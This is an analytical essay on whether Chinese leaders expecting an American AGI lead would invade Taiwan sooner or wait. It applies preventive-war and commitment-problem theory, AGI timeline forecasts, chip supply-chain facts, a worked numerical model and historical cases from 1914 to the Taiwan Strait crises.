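# AGI timelines and Beijing's decision on Taiwan: would an expected American AI lead make China attack sooner or wait?

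## Taiwan, AGI and the two opposed arguments

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, about 70 nautical miles from mainland China at the narrowest point of the Taiwan Strait. The People's Republic of China claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Debate about whether and when it might do so now overlaps with debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The United States leads in the most advanced AI, China follows closely, and many strategists expect the technology to change how much power each country has. That expectation has led to two opposite conclusions about what Beijing should do.

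The early-action argument is that Chinese leaders who expect the United States to reach AGI first have reason to attack Taiwan sooner. American AGI might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. A much smaller advantage could still put Taiwan out of reach. Beijing would then face a closing window, a limited period in which it could still take the island by force. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) add that an attack would also slow American AI development, which depends on chips made in Taiwan. They think politics will still matter most in Beijing's decision, with AI as an additional motive.

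In the argument for waiting, the same shift in power occurs, but China shares in it. The American lead is generally thought to be a matter of months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026). A country that close behind can be a fast follower, letting its rival fund a breakthrough and then quickly copying and applying it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would improve as AI did, and Beijing would avoid a war it might lose. AGI also doesn't turn into power by itself. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a bearable cost, and this could fail, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington security think tank.

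The disagreement depends on a few beliefs, most of them about timing. To hurry because of AI, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AGI is near, that the United States will get there first, that its lead will last long enough to become military strength, and that an attack before then could succeed. Unless they believe all four, AI gives them no reason to hurry. But they would have a reason to wait only if they also expected China's position to improve over time, or at least hold steady.

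If China acted on the early-action argument, it would be fighting a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects a later war, or a later peace, to be worse. Preventive wars usually concern dangers years away, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an enemy who seems about to strike within hours or days. The early-action argument therefore doesn't require an imminent American attack, only that Beijing expect China to be weaker in the future. This would be an unusual preventive war because Beijing would attack Taiwan out of concern about the future strength of the United States, rather than Taiwan's own.

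### Beijing's claim and Washington's ambiguity

China's claim to Taiwan is far older than any concern about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, summarizes its history. The Qing Empire took control of the island in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. The Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took it over in 1945 and retreated there in 1949, when the Communist Party won the civil war. Party leaders have wanted the island ever since, and they tie its recovery to what they call the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation. A 2022 Chinese government White Paper makes unification a condition of that rejuvenation, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). Xi Jinping, China's leader, has tied his own legacy to unification, and the Council on Foreign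 Relations article concludes that Beijing would want Taiwan whatever the island's economic worth. AI might therefore change when force looks attractive to Beijing, but Beijing would still want the island if AGI never arrived.

The National People’s Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) puts the claim in legal form. It describes Taiwan as part of China, treats the dispute as a leftover of the civil war, and makes unification the duty of all Chinese people, the Taiwanese included. It commits the state to seek unification peacefully. Article 8 then names three circumstances that would justify "non-peaceful means":

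- secessionist forces bring about Taiwan's separation from China in fact;
- major incidents occur that would lead to separation;
- the possibilities for peaceful reunification run out completely.

In the English version, the state "shall" use such means in these cases, but the Chinese verb, *dé*, is closer to "may". The decision rests with the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Article 8 doesn't mention the military balance or set a date. But its last condition is loose enough that a leadership convinced American AI would protect Taiwan permanently could declare peaceful unification impossible and stay within its own law.

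The United States deliberately leaves it uncertain whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Washington moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing on January 1, 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but takes no position of its own on the island's sovereignty, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains. The Taiwan Relations Act, also of 1979, commits the United States to supply defensive arms and to maintain its own capacity to resist force against Taiwan. It does not oblige American forces to defend the island, and for decades presidents mostly declined to say whether they would. The 2025 US National Security Strategy, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, keeps the declared policy and makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch".

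Recent presidents have taken the policy in opposite directions. Joe Biden pledged to defend Taiwan. Donald Trump, at the time of his May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, said that only he knew whether he would, and told Fox News that he was not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. He also held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a bargaining chip. The package still awaited his approval in November, when Xi warned him of "great turbulence" if he mishandled the issue, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis cautions against reading a lasting change of policy into such remarks. Still, they leave Beijing unsure whether a president would choose to defend Taiwan. AI cannot settle that question, because a technological lead would affect how well the United States could fight much more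 than whether a president would choose to.

### The 2027 date

Discussion of a possible attack often focuses on 2027, a date that originally had nothing to do with AGI. On March 9, 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the threat to Taiwan was manifest "in the next six years". That period, which runs to 2027, became known as the "Davidson window". He was answering Senator Dan Sullivan, who had asked how China's recent aggressiveness affected his timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson cited the ships, aircraft and rockets that China was fielding, and its conduct in Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Tibet and several disputed borders and seas. He feared that Beijing was bringing forward its ambition to supplant American leadership, which it had long set for 2050, and he said Taiwan was an ambition for before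 then. His answer did not mention AI, and ChatGPT was not released until twenty months later.

Firmer evidence for the date came in February 2023, when William Burns, then CIA director, said at Georgetown University that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. That year is also the PLA's centenary, as *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) points out. According to Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023), Burns immediately added that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. DW reported that he repeated this in a television interview the same month and said China seemed unsure it could take the island.

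An order to be ready to attack gives a leader that option without committing him to it, but many people took the order as a plan to attack. When US intelligence agencies reported in March 2026 that China had no current plan to invade in 2027, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) observed that this contradicted a widespread interpretation of Burns's statement. The agencies' finding is consistent with what Burns actually said. For the early-action argument, the readiness date is best treated as the earliest date to expect an attack, because before then Xi would be sending forces that had not yet reached the standard he had set for them.

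### When AGI might arrive

An AGI timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive, and informed people's timelines now differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the near end of that range. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. They noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, and FutureSearch records that they moved them earlier again in early 2026.

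In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI systems' abilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier,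 their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests), got much later dates in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster's date is 2047 and the median expert's is 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A forecaster who held the experts'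 numbers would therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2039 at only 20% (a quarter of 80%), and would reach even odds some years after 2050.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. An automated AI researcher is narrower than a system that beats professionals in every desk job, so comparing 2027 directly with 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. But Lifland and colleagues also see a substantial chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly everything before 2028, which is in most respects a higher bar than the panel's. The panel also answered six months before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. The rest of the gap looks like a real disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development, and so how soon AGI might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

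If the panel's numbers are right, AI gives Beijing very little reason to attack in 2027 rather than 2035. If the AI Futures Project's are right, an attack meant to forestall American AGI might have to begin within months. Yet Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and maybe the model itself, which would strengthen the argument for waiting. Forecasts also change faster than armies can respond. In August the most bullish author gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029; by November all of the authors expected one in 2027. Beijing's own timeline is the one that matters here, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent.

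### Chips and export controls

American AI development depends on Taiwan's chip factories. Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning chips and processing capacity. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the vast majority of Nvidia's best ones in Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform also relies on 150 supply-chain partners on the island, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, but those chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable component. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become much less dependent on Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

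US export controls restrict what China can get from the same supply chain, including advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, such as the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls, and the Trump administration had relaxed some of them by August 2025. Chinese firms have designed substitute chips, but these lagged in performance, and the firms struggled to produce them in quantity without the restricted machines. The head of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said access to advanced chips was the company's biggest problem.

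Many analysts used to think that chipmaking protected Taiwan as a "silicon shield", because a war would cut off China's chip supply along with everyone else's. Export controls weaken this shield, since China loses less from the destruction of factories whose best products it cannot buy. Chinese regulators are even considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign factories to make their advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations article takes this as a sign that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its chip plants, which seems right. But Beijing might still want to deny those plants to the Americans, and it would lose less by doing so if China no longer relied on TSMC. It would also have a limited time to act, separate from any deadline set by AGI, because an attack on Taiwan would set back American AI less as TSMC becomes able to make and package more chips in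 Arizona.

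## How an expected shift in power can cause war

Both arguments about Taiwan concern an expected change in relative strength. Political scientists have long studied how such expectations lead to war, and they disagree about whether the rising or the declining state has reason to attack.

In A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory (1958), the rising state is the likely attacker. A power transition occurs when the weaker of two rival states becomes the stronger, or is expected to. Organski described a dominant state that runs an international order that suits it and its friends. War is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws roughly level, because a much weaker one would have little hope of winning. If China is the challenger, an American lead in AGI should make war less likely, since China would fall further from parity. The danger would be greater if China caught up. However,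 *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) found little support for the theory's main empirical implications.

Copeland (2000) objects that a rising state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, because if it waits, it can get what it wants more easily and with smaller losses. Copeland expects major wars to come from a state that is militarily dominant but declining. Where there are several great powers, a declining state will attack the others only if it has a large military advantage. Where there are only two, it may attack when it is merely equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker. The risk of war grows as the decline comes to look deep and inevitable.

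China is militarily weaker than the United States, so Copeland's theory supports the early-action argument only under narrow conditions. The world would have to count as having two great powers, and Chinese leaders would have to think that falling behind in AI was permanent. A gap of a few months that they expected to close would not be enough. The theory is also about wars between great powers, and an attack on Taiwan might not become one.

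Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, treats the fear of decline as a motive that can contribute to war. Its strength depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline militarily, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses. The decline is relative to a rival, so a country whose forces are improving every year can still feel this motive if its rival's are improving faster. China could be in that position. But Levy adds that weaker states rarely act on the motive, because they doubt they would win. They also have alternatives, such as finding allies or rebuilding their strength at home. Rebuilding, which for China would include investing in its own AI, may be the better choice when the military threat isn't immediate.

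### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that most accounts of preventive war don't explain why the two states fail to reach a settlement. War harms both sides, so states that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. A rising state in particular doesn't want its rival to attack while the rising state is still weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions, now and later, that are generous enough to prevent an attack.

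Fearon argues that such deals fail because of a commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and no world government exists to enforce its promises, so its rival does not believe them today. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

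In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". Fearon thinks the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining great leverage over the oil supply. The United States had no fear of an Iraqi invasion. Beijing might fear a peace in which Washington, once safe from Chinese retaliation, recognizes Taiwan as a separate country.

The theory also doesn't require either side to misjudge the other's motives. An American president could sincerely promise to leave Taiwan's status alone, and Beijing could believe the promise but still worry about the next president, who would face a weaker China.

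Fearon describes two ways to avoid this kind of war. The declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. Its bargaining position would then not weaken, so it would not need to fight now. China's Anti-Secession Law looks like an attempt at such a commitment, although a threat to start a hopeless war is hard to believe. Alternatively, the rising state could give away or limit some of its new strength. European powers once did this by allowing their rivals "compensation" for their own territorial gains. Selling China more advanced chips might have a similar effect, whatever the reason for the sales.

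### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that controlling Taiwan is worth 1 a year to China, and that each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. Permanent control is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An invasion now has a 0.5 chance of success and does China 3 worth of damage whether it wins or loses, and a failed invasion leaves it with nothing. Invading now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2.

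The status quo also has some value for Beijing, because Taiwan is not formally independent and unification remains possible. Suppose it is worth 0.3 a year, or 3 in total. Peace is then worth more to Beijing than war, so China does not attack.

Now suppose Beijing expects American AGI to end this arrangement next year. Invasion would become hopeless, so Taiwan would no longer fear it and would separate for good. China would get 0.3 this year and nothing afterwards. Since war is still worth 2 today, China attacks.

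This result depends on two separate changes, one in China's military chances and one in what it gets from peace. Either change alone leaves China better off holding back:

| What Beijing expects from next year | Value of attacking now | Value of holding off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 3 | Hold off |
| Invasion becomes hopeless; status quo still worth 0.3 a year | 2 | 3 | Hold off |
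| Invasion still has a 0.5 chance; status quo worth nothing | 2 | 2.1, by attacking next year | Hold off |
| Invasion becomes hopeless; status quo worth nothing | 2 | 0.3 | Attack now |

The second row matters most for the debate about Taiwan. If a war is not worth fighting today, the prospect that it will be harder later does not give Beijing a reason to start it. China already preferred a peace worth 3 to a war worth 2, so it loses nothing when the option of war disappears. It would have reason to attack now only if the shift also worsened what it expects in peace. With these numbers, the value of the status quo would have to fall from 0.3 a year to below about 0.19.

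In Fearon's model, the terms a state gets in peace depend on how well it could do in a war, so a state that loses military power can expect worse terms. This applies to Taiwan only to the extent that China's military threat is what prevents formal independence. If Taiwanese voters or American presidents would avoid that step even without the threat, Beijing could lose its ability to invade and still keep most of what it has now.

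The third row shows why a distant AGI date gives Beijing no reason to hurry. If invasion will be just as feasible next year, China does slightly better by keeping the status quo for another year and then attacking. The same reasoning applies each year until the last year before the window closes.

### Shifts too large and too fast to repay

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) turned this reasoning into a general condition that also covers coups and civil wars. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits, and one of them is weaker now but will soon be strong. To prevent a war, the weaker side can offer its opponent all of this year's benefits and a share of future ones, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then secure by fighting. If its best offer is worth less than the opponent could secure by fighting now, the opponent fights.

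In symbols, bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining countries could each secure by fighting, B is the value of the whole stream, t is the current year, and δ is the weight on next year (0.9 in the example). The left side measures how much power shifts in one year. The right side is the surplus the two countries preserve by avoiding war.

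In the worked example, China can get 2 by attacking. This year, Taiwan and the United States could give it at most full control of the island, which is worth 1. If China expects nothing after that, no offer is large enough. If the shift is smaller, China might still expect a future worth 1.5 from next year on. That is worth 1.35 today, so a concession worth 0.65 this year would be enough to keep the peace. A slower shift also helps because it leaves more years to compensate China.

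How large a shift has to be depends heavily on what the stronger side would do with its strength. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, and c is the declining state's cost of fighting. Treating Taiwan and the United States as a single rising side, the example's numbers give a threshold for p₂ of about 0.59. In other words, an increase in the defenders' chance of winning from 50% to just over 59% would be enough to cause a war. Powell's condition is much harder to meet with the same numbers. The defenders would need to be able to secure about 8.9 of the total 10 by force next year, which means almost certain victory at very little cost.

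The two results differ because Fearon lets the rising side dictate terms after the shift, so it takes everything it can without provoking a war, whereas Powell's condition counts only what the rising side could secure by fighting. A modest American advantage could therefore be dangerous for Taiwan if Beijing expected Washington to exploit it fully. If Beijing expected some restraint, only something close to a decisive strategic advantage would rule out a bargain.

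Concessions over Taiwan would be harder to arrange than this arithmetic implies, because territory is a source of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. A foothold on Taiwan would likewise make it easier for Beijing to take the rest, and Taipei could not expect to get the foothold back. The most anyone could realistically offer China is therefore far less than full control, so a smaller shift in power than the formulas imply could lead to war.

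The standard account also does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out in *The Armed Peace*. Fearon assumes that the winner gets its way permanently. But if American AGI were powerful enough to make Taiwan impossible to invade, it might also let the United States take the island back. In the example, if China could hold Taiwan for only five years, war would be worth about −1. Attacking would be better than accepting the loss of the status quo only if China could hold the island for roughly eleven years or more. So the greater the American advantage that Beijing fears, the less it gains by seizing Taiwan first, unless the attack also delays American AI or Washington would be unwilling to fight for the island's return.

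### Uncertain and hidden shifts

Beijing cannot know whether or when AGI will change the balance. Suppose there is a chance q that next year invasion becomes hopeless and the status quo becomes worth nothing to China, and that otherwise nothing ever changes. Waiting is then worth 0.3 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 3, or 3 − 2.7q. War is worth 2, so China does better by attacking if q is greater than about 37%. It could therefore prefer war even if it thought the shift was less likely than not.

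This assumes that China gets no warning it can use. If it could find out next year that the shift was coming and still invade with a 0.5 chance of success, waiting would be worth 3 − 0.9q, which is always more than 2. A government can wait if it trusts its intelligence services to warn it in time, but may not be able to if it fears a sudden breakthrough.

According to *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014), most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. If its rival can see the decision to invest, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to build up in secret and reveal its new strength once it is too late to prevent. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup. The political scientist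 David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, emphasizes that military investments take time to add strength, which gives the rival time to attack. In Lake's summary, the danger increases when a war would bring smaller losses and when there is more uncertainty about the other side's program.

AGI only partly fits Debs and Monteiro's model. Much of the investment is visible in chip purchases and new products. A foreign government cannot as easily tell how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough, or how soon armed forces could use one, and this is the kind of uncertainty that makes preventive attacks possible in the model. Even if everything were visible, the model's peaceful outcome might not carry over to AGI, because a Chinese threat against Taiwan would have to stop the United States from developing a technology that American companies also want for commercial reasons. *The Risks of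 Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this body of theory to AGI and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

### If China expects to grow stronger

The same model supports waiting if AI helps the PLA more than it helps Taiwan's defenders. Suppose China's chance of a successful invasion will rise from 0.5 now to 0.8 next year. An invasion next year would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. Waiting a year to invade is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 5, or about 4.8, compared with 2 for attacking now. This example illustrates Copeland's objection to Organski.

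But waiting in this case means a later and better-prepared war. Once China could get 5 by fighting, a status quo worth 3 would no longer satisfy it, and Taiwan and the United States would have to offer it the equivalent of 0.5 a year to keep the peace. If China's chance of success improved but stayed below 0.6, the status quo would remain better than war, and China would have no reason to attack at either date.

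If China is expected to gain power, the commitment problem also reverses, because Beijing becomes the side that cannot credibly promise restraint. Taipei or Washington might then want to act early, perhaps by settling Taiwan's status while they still could. Levy notes that two rivals can feel the preventive motive at the same time, for instance when a global power fears for its position worldwide while a regional power fears for its position in its own region. China and the United States could both feel it if each believed that AI favored the other.

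### What the model leaves out

The example's numbers represent what Chinese leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Each additional 10 percentage points in the estimated chance of success adds 1 to the value of war. If overconfident generals persuaded Xi that the chance was above 60%, an invasion would look better than the status quo even without AI. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff or conceal them. The United States might be unable to prove how capable its military AI was without showing China how to counter it. According to *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, data on actual power is not enough to test the theory of preventive war properly, and researchers also need a measure of what leaders expected.

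The model also leaves out domestic politics, treating China as a single actor that weighs gains against losses. Levy expects the preventive motive to depend also on leaders' attitudes to risk, their security at home and the military's political influence. He cites psychological research showing that people care more about losing something than about gaining the same thing. A leader who saw the end of the status quo as a loss might therefore attack even if q were well below 37%. Powell adds that war can result from a power struggle between factions inside a country that cannot commit to sharing what the country has, even where a united government would have kept the peace.

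Nuclear risk could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for China, and controlling Taiwan forever would be worth 10. Each percentage point of nuclear risk would then subtract 1 from the value of invading. Even if China expected to lose the status quo completely by waiting, the case most favorable to early action, a 1.7% nuclear risk would make invading no better than accepting that loss. Levy cites Richard Betts's judgment that the likelihood of preventive war was "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age.

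Beijing might also see Taiwan as indivisible, which would rule out a deal giving it a 0.3 share. Fearon accepts that an indivisible aim could in principle make war rational, but thinks issues usually seem indivisible because of domestic politics. Powell argues that even then, both sides would do better to draw lots for the island, with the same odds as a war. In the example, the draw would be worth 5 to China, compared with 2 for an invasion, because it would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser would have a strong incentive to ignore the result, so indivisibility is also a commitment problem.

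Even if we knew everything Beijing believes, the model could not reliably predict war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that once they hold, explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

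## What past closing windows show

Leaders have often argued that war now would be better than war later. It is harder to say how many wars that belief has caused, because scholars have counted different things. Richard Ned Lebow published *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* in 1984, when many Americans feared that new Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability" for the United States. The Soviet Union never attacked, but one peaceful case is weak evidence of how often states attack when they have such a window.

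Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. Lindley used existing databases of who started each war and which states wanted to change the status quo, and classed a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. Lindley's best estimate is that 29% of the wars fit, with a range of 19–33% depending on the coding rules. The states that started these wars had less than half the power of their targets, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation.

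The method cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, and it would probably count an invasion of Taiwan as neither, even if fear of American AI had determined its date. China wants to change Taiwan's status, so Lindley's rule would class the invasion as an ordinary war of revision.

A count of wars also leaves out every window that closed peacefully. Bell and Johnson dealt with this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* by studying pairs of states to see what made one attack the other. They used a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and, from that, its chances of winning a later war. When one state's expected chances improved, the other became more likely to start a war against it. This is the best statistical support for the early-action argument, though the expectations come from a model and leaders may have had different ones.

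In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow finds less support for the closing-window argument in a data set of wars since 1648. Rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material interest, and far more often for standing. The two findings are compatible, because fear of decline can make a war more likely without being its main motive. A war over Taiwan could easily be such a case, since Beijing wants the island largely for national standing.

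Many of the windows that leaders see may not exist. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera lists fluctuating power among the conditions that make war more likely, but he thinks such fluctuations are rare today and that policymakers often imagine them. He tests the idea with case studies of how leaders reasoned, which are better evidence of how windows lead to war than of how often they do. The clearest case is Japan in 1941. An American embargo would have exhausted Japan's oil stocks within two years, and American shipbuilding was about to end Japan's brief naval lead in the Pacific. Japan attacked a country with about ten times its industrial power and lost.

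### Two attacks and two decisions to hold back

German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to complete a large military buildup by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, argued that Germany would never again have such a good chance. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was more cautious. He wanted Austria-Hungary to crush Serbia quickly, and accepted the risk that Russia would intervene because he thought a war in 1914 would go better than one a year or two later. In 1918 he conceded that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. Yet Germany had let a better opportunity pass in 1905, when Russia was losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution. The closing window did not produce a war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to gamble once a crisis came.

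The United States faced a similar prospect after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. NSC-68, a government planning paper of April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. Some officials wanted to attack first. Truman's navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the air force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman refused, and the United States rearmed instead. NSC-68 had argued that most Americans would find such a war repugnant, and that atomic bombing would probably not make Moscow surrender or stop its armies from overrunning Europe. Eisenhower's advisers reopened the question in 1953, and he also decided against preventive war.

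In 1969 China was the potential target of a Soviet attack. It had tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and Soviet leaders could expect that within years it would have missiles able to reach their main cities. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration gave no encouragement. An attack might also have missed some weapons and started a long war with the world's most populous country. Beijing agreed to border talks that autumn. Historians still dispute whether the Soviet Union came close to attacking or was only trying to frighten China into negotiating.

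In 1981, Israel had an unusually precise deadline for attacking Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The Israeli government thought the reactor could give Iraq a bomb within several years, but expected technicians to load its fuel within months. Bombing it after that might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, also faced an election on June 30 and doubted that his opponent would order a strike. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7. Iraq, already at war with Iran, could do little in response, but it then pursued a bomb in secret and with more resources.

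Leaders in all four countries expected their position to worsen, so that expectation cannot explain why Germany and Israel attacked while the United States and the Soviet Union held back. The risks of attacking explain more of the difference. Israel could remove the danger in one raid, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union would each have started an enormous war that it might not have won, and each could keep its position tolerable by building more weapons. An invasion of Taiwan would be much more like the attacks they decided against than like Israel's raid, because it could lead to war with a nuclear power. It would also leave American AI laboratories standing, though it could cut off their supply of chips.

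The German case makes this less reassuring. Bethmann-Hollweg supported an attack on a small country with a powerful protector, hoping the protector would stay out and thinking it better to find out early whether it would. Chinese leaders could make the same gamble over Taiwan without deciding they wanted a war with the United States.

### When China has used force

China's record fits the theory fairly well. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) examined the 23 territorial disputes China had been party to since 1949. China offered concessions in seventeen disputes and used force in six, sixteen times in all, counting only episodes that involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent. Fravel found that China usually fought when its bargaining power in a dispute was declining, meaning that its share of the contested land or its ability to project military force over that land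 was shrinking. New enemy capabilities for fighting over the area can cause such a decline, and a military AI advantage that made Taiwan easier to defend would be one such capability.

The 1962 war with India shows the pattern. That spring and summer, Indian troops set up 34 posts in the eastern part of the disputed border and 36 in the west, where they took control of about 3,000 square kilometers. China first tried to block them, but by late August its leaders had concluded that only force would stop the advance, and they attacked in October. Unrest in Xinjiang and preparations on Taiwan for an attack on the mainland made the Indian moves look more threatening.

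Fravel's data set leaves out two of China's largest wars because neither was mainly about territory. In 1950 China entered the Korean War as American forces advanced toward its border. Van Evera attributes the decision to fear of an American invasion of Manchuria. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam, which had begun hosting Soviet forces and had overthrown a Chinese partner in Cambodia. Both wars fit better with Christensen's approach in *Windows and War*, which looks for closing windows in China's overall strategic position, while Fravel looks at each dispute separately. AGI could worsen both China's overall position and its position in individual disputes.

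Taiwan gives the most relevant evidence:

- In 1954 the United States and Taiwan were discussing a defense treaty. Mao told the Politburo that China had to find a way to prevent it, and in September the PLA began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan. Washington and Taipei signed the treaty in December anyway.
- In 1958 China shelled Jinmen again, after more American aircraft had arrived and the United States had planned to base nuclear-capable missiles on Taiwan. Mao chose the moment partly to rally support for the Great Leap Forward, his drive to industrialize China.
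- In 1995–96 China fired missiles near Taiwan as support for independence grew there and Washington granted its president a visa.

China did not try to take the main island in any of these crises, and lacked the means to do so. The crises are therefore better evidence that decline leads Beijing to make threats and use limited force than that it leads Beijing to invade. They also concerned changes that Chinese leaders could see happening, such as treaty talks and arms deliveries, so Beijing did not need to forecast a technology.

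American reassurance helped when the threat to China was political. In 1962 the United States told China that it would not support an attack from Taiwan, and the crisis passed. In 1999 and 2002 it helped calm disputes by signaling that it did not support moves by Taiwan toward formal independence. A president could still offer that assurance if the United States had AGI, but could not easily give up the military advantage.

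Not everyone accepts that decline explains these conflicts. According to the Free Press Journal's *What Vijay Gokhale's China's Wars Reveals About Beijing's Strategy*, Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, argues that China fought India in 1962 to humiliate India's leaders and win a political victory, and that the 1958 shelling was partly a test of American and Soviet commitments. Fravel's theory does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s, which were meant to pressure Hanoi and resist Soviet influence.

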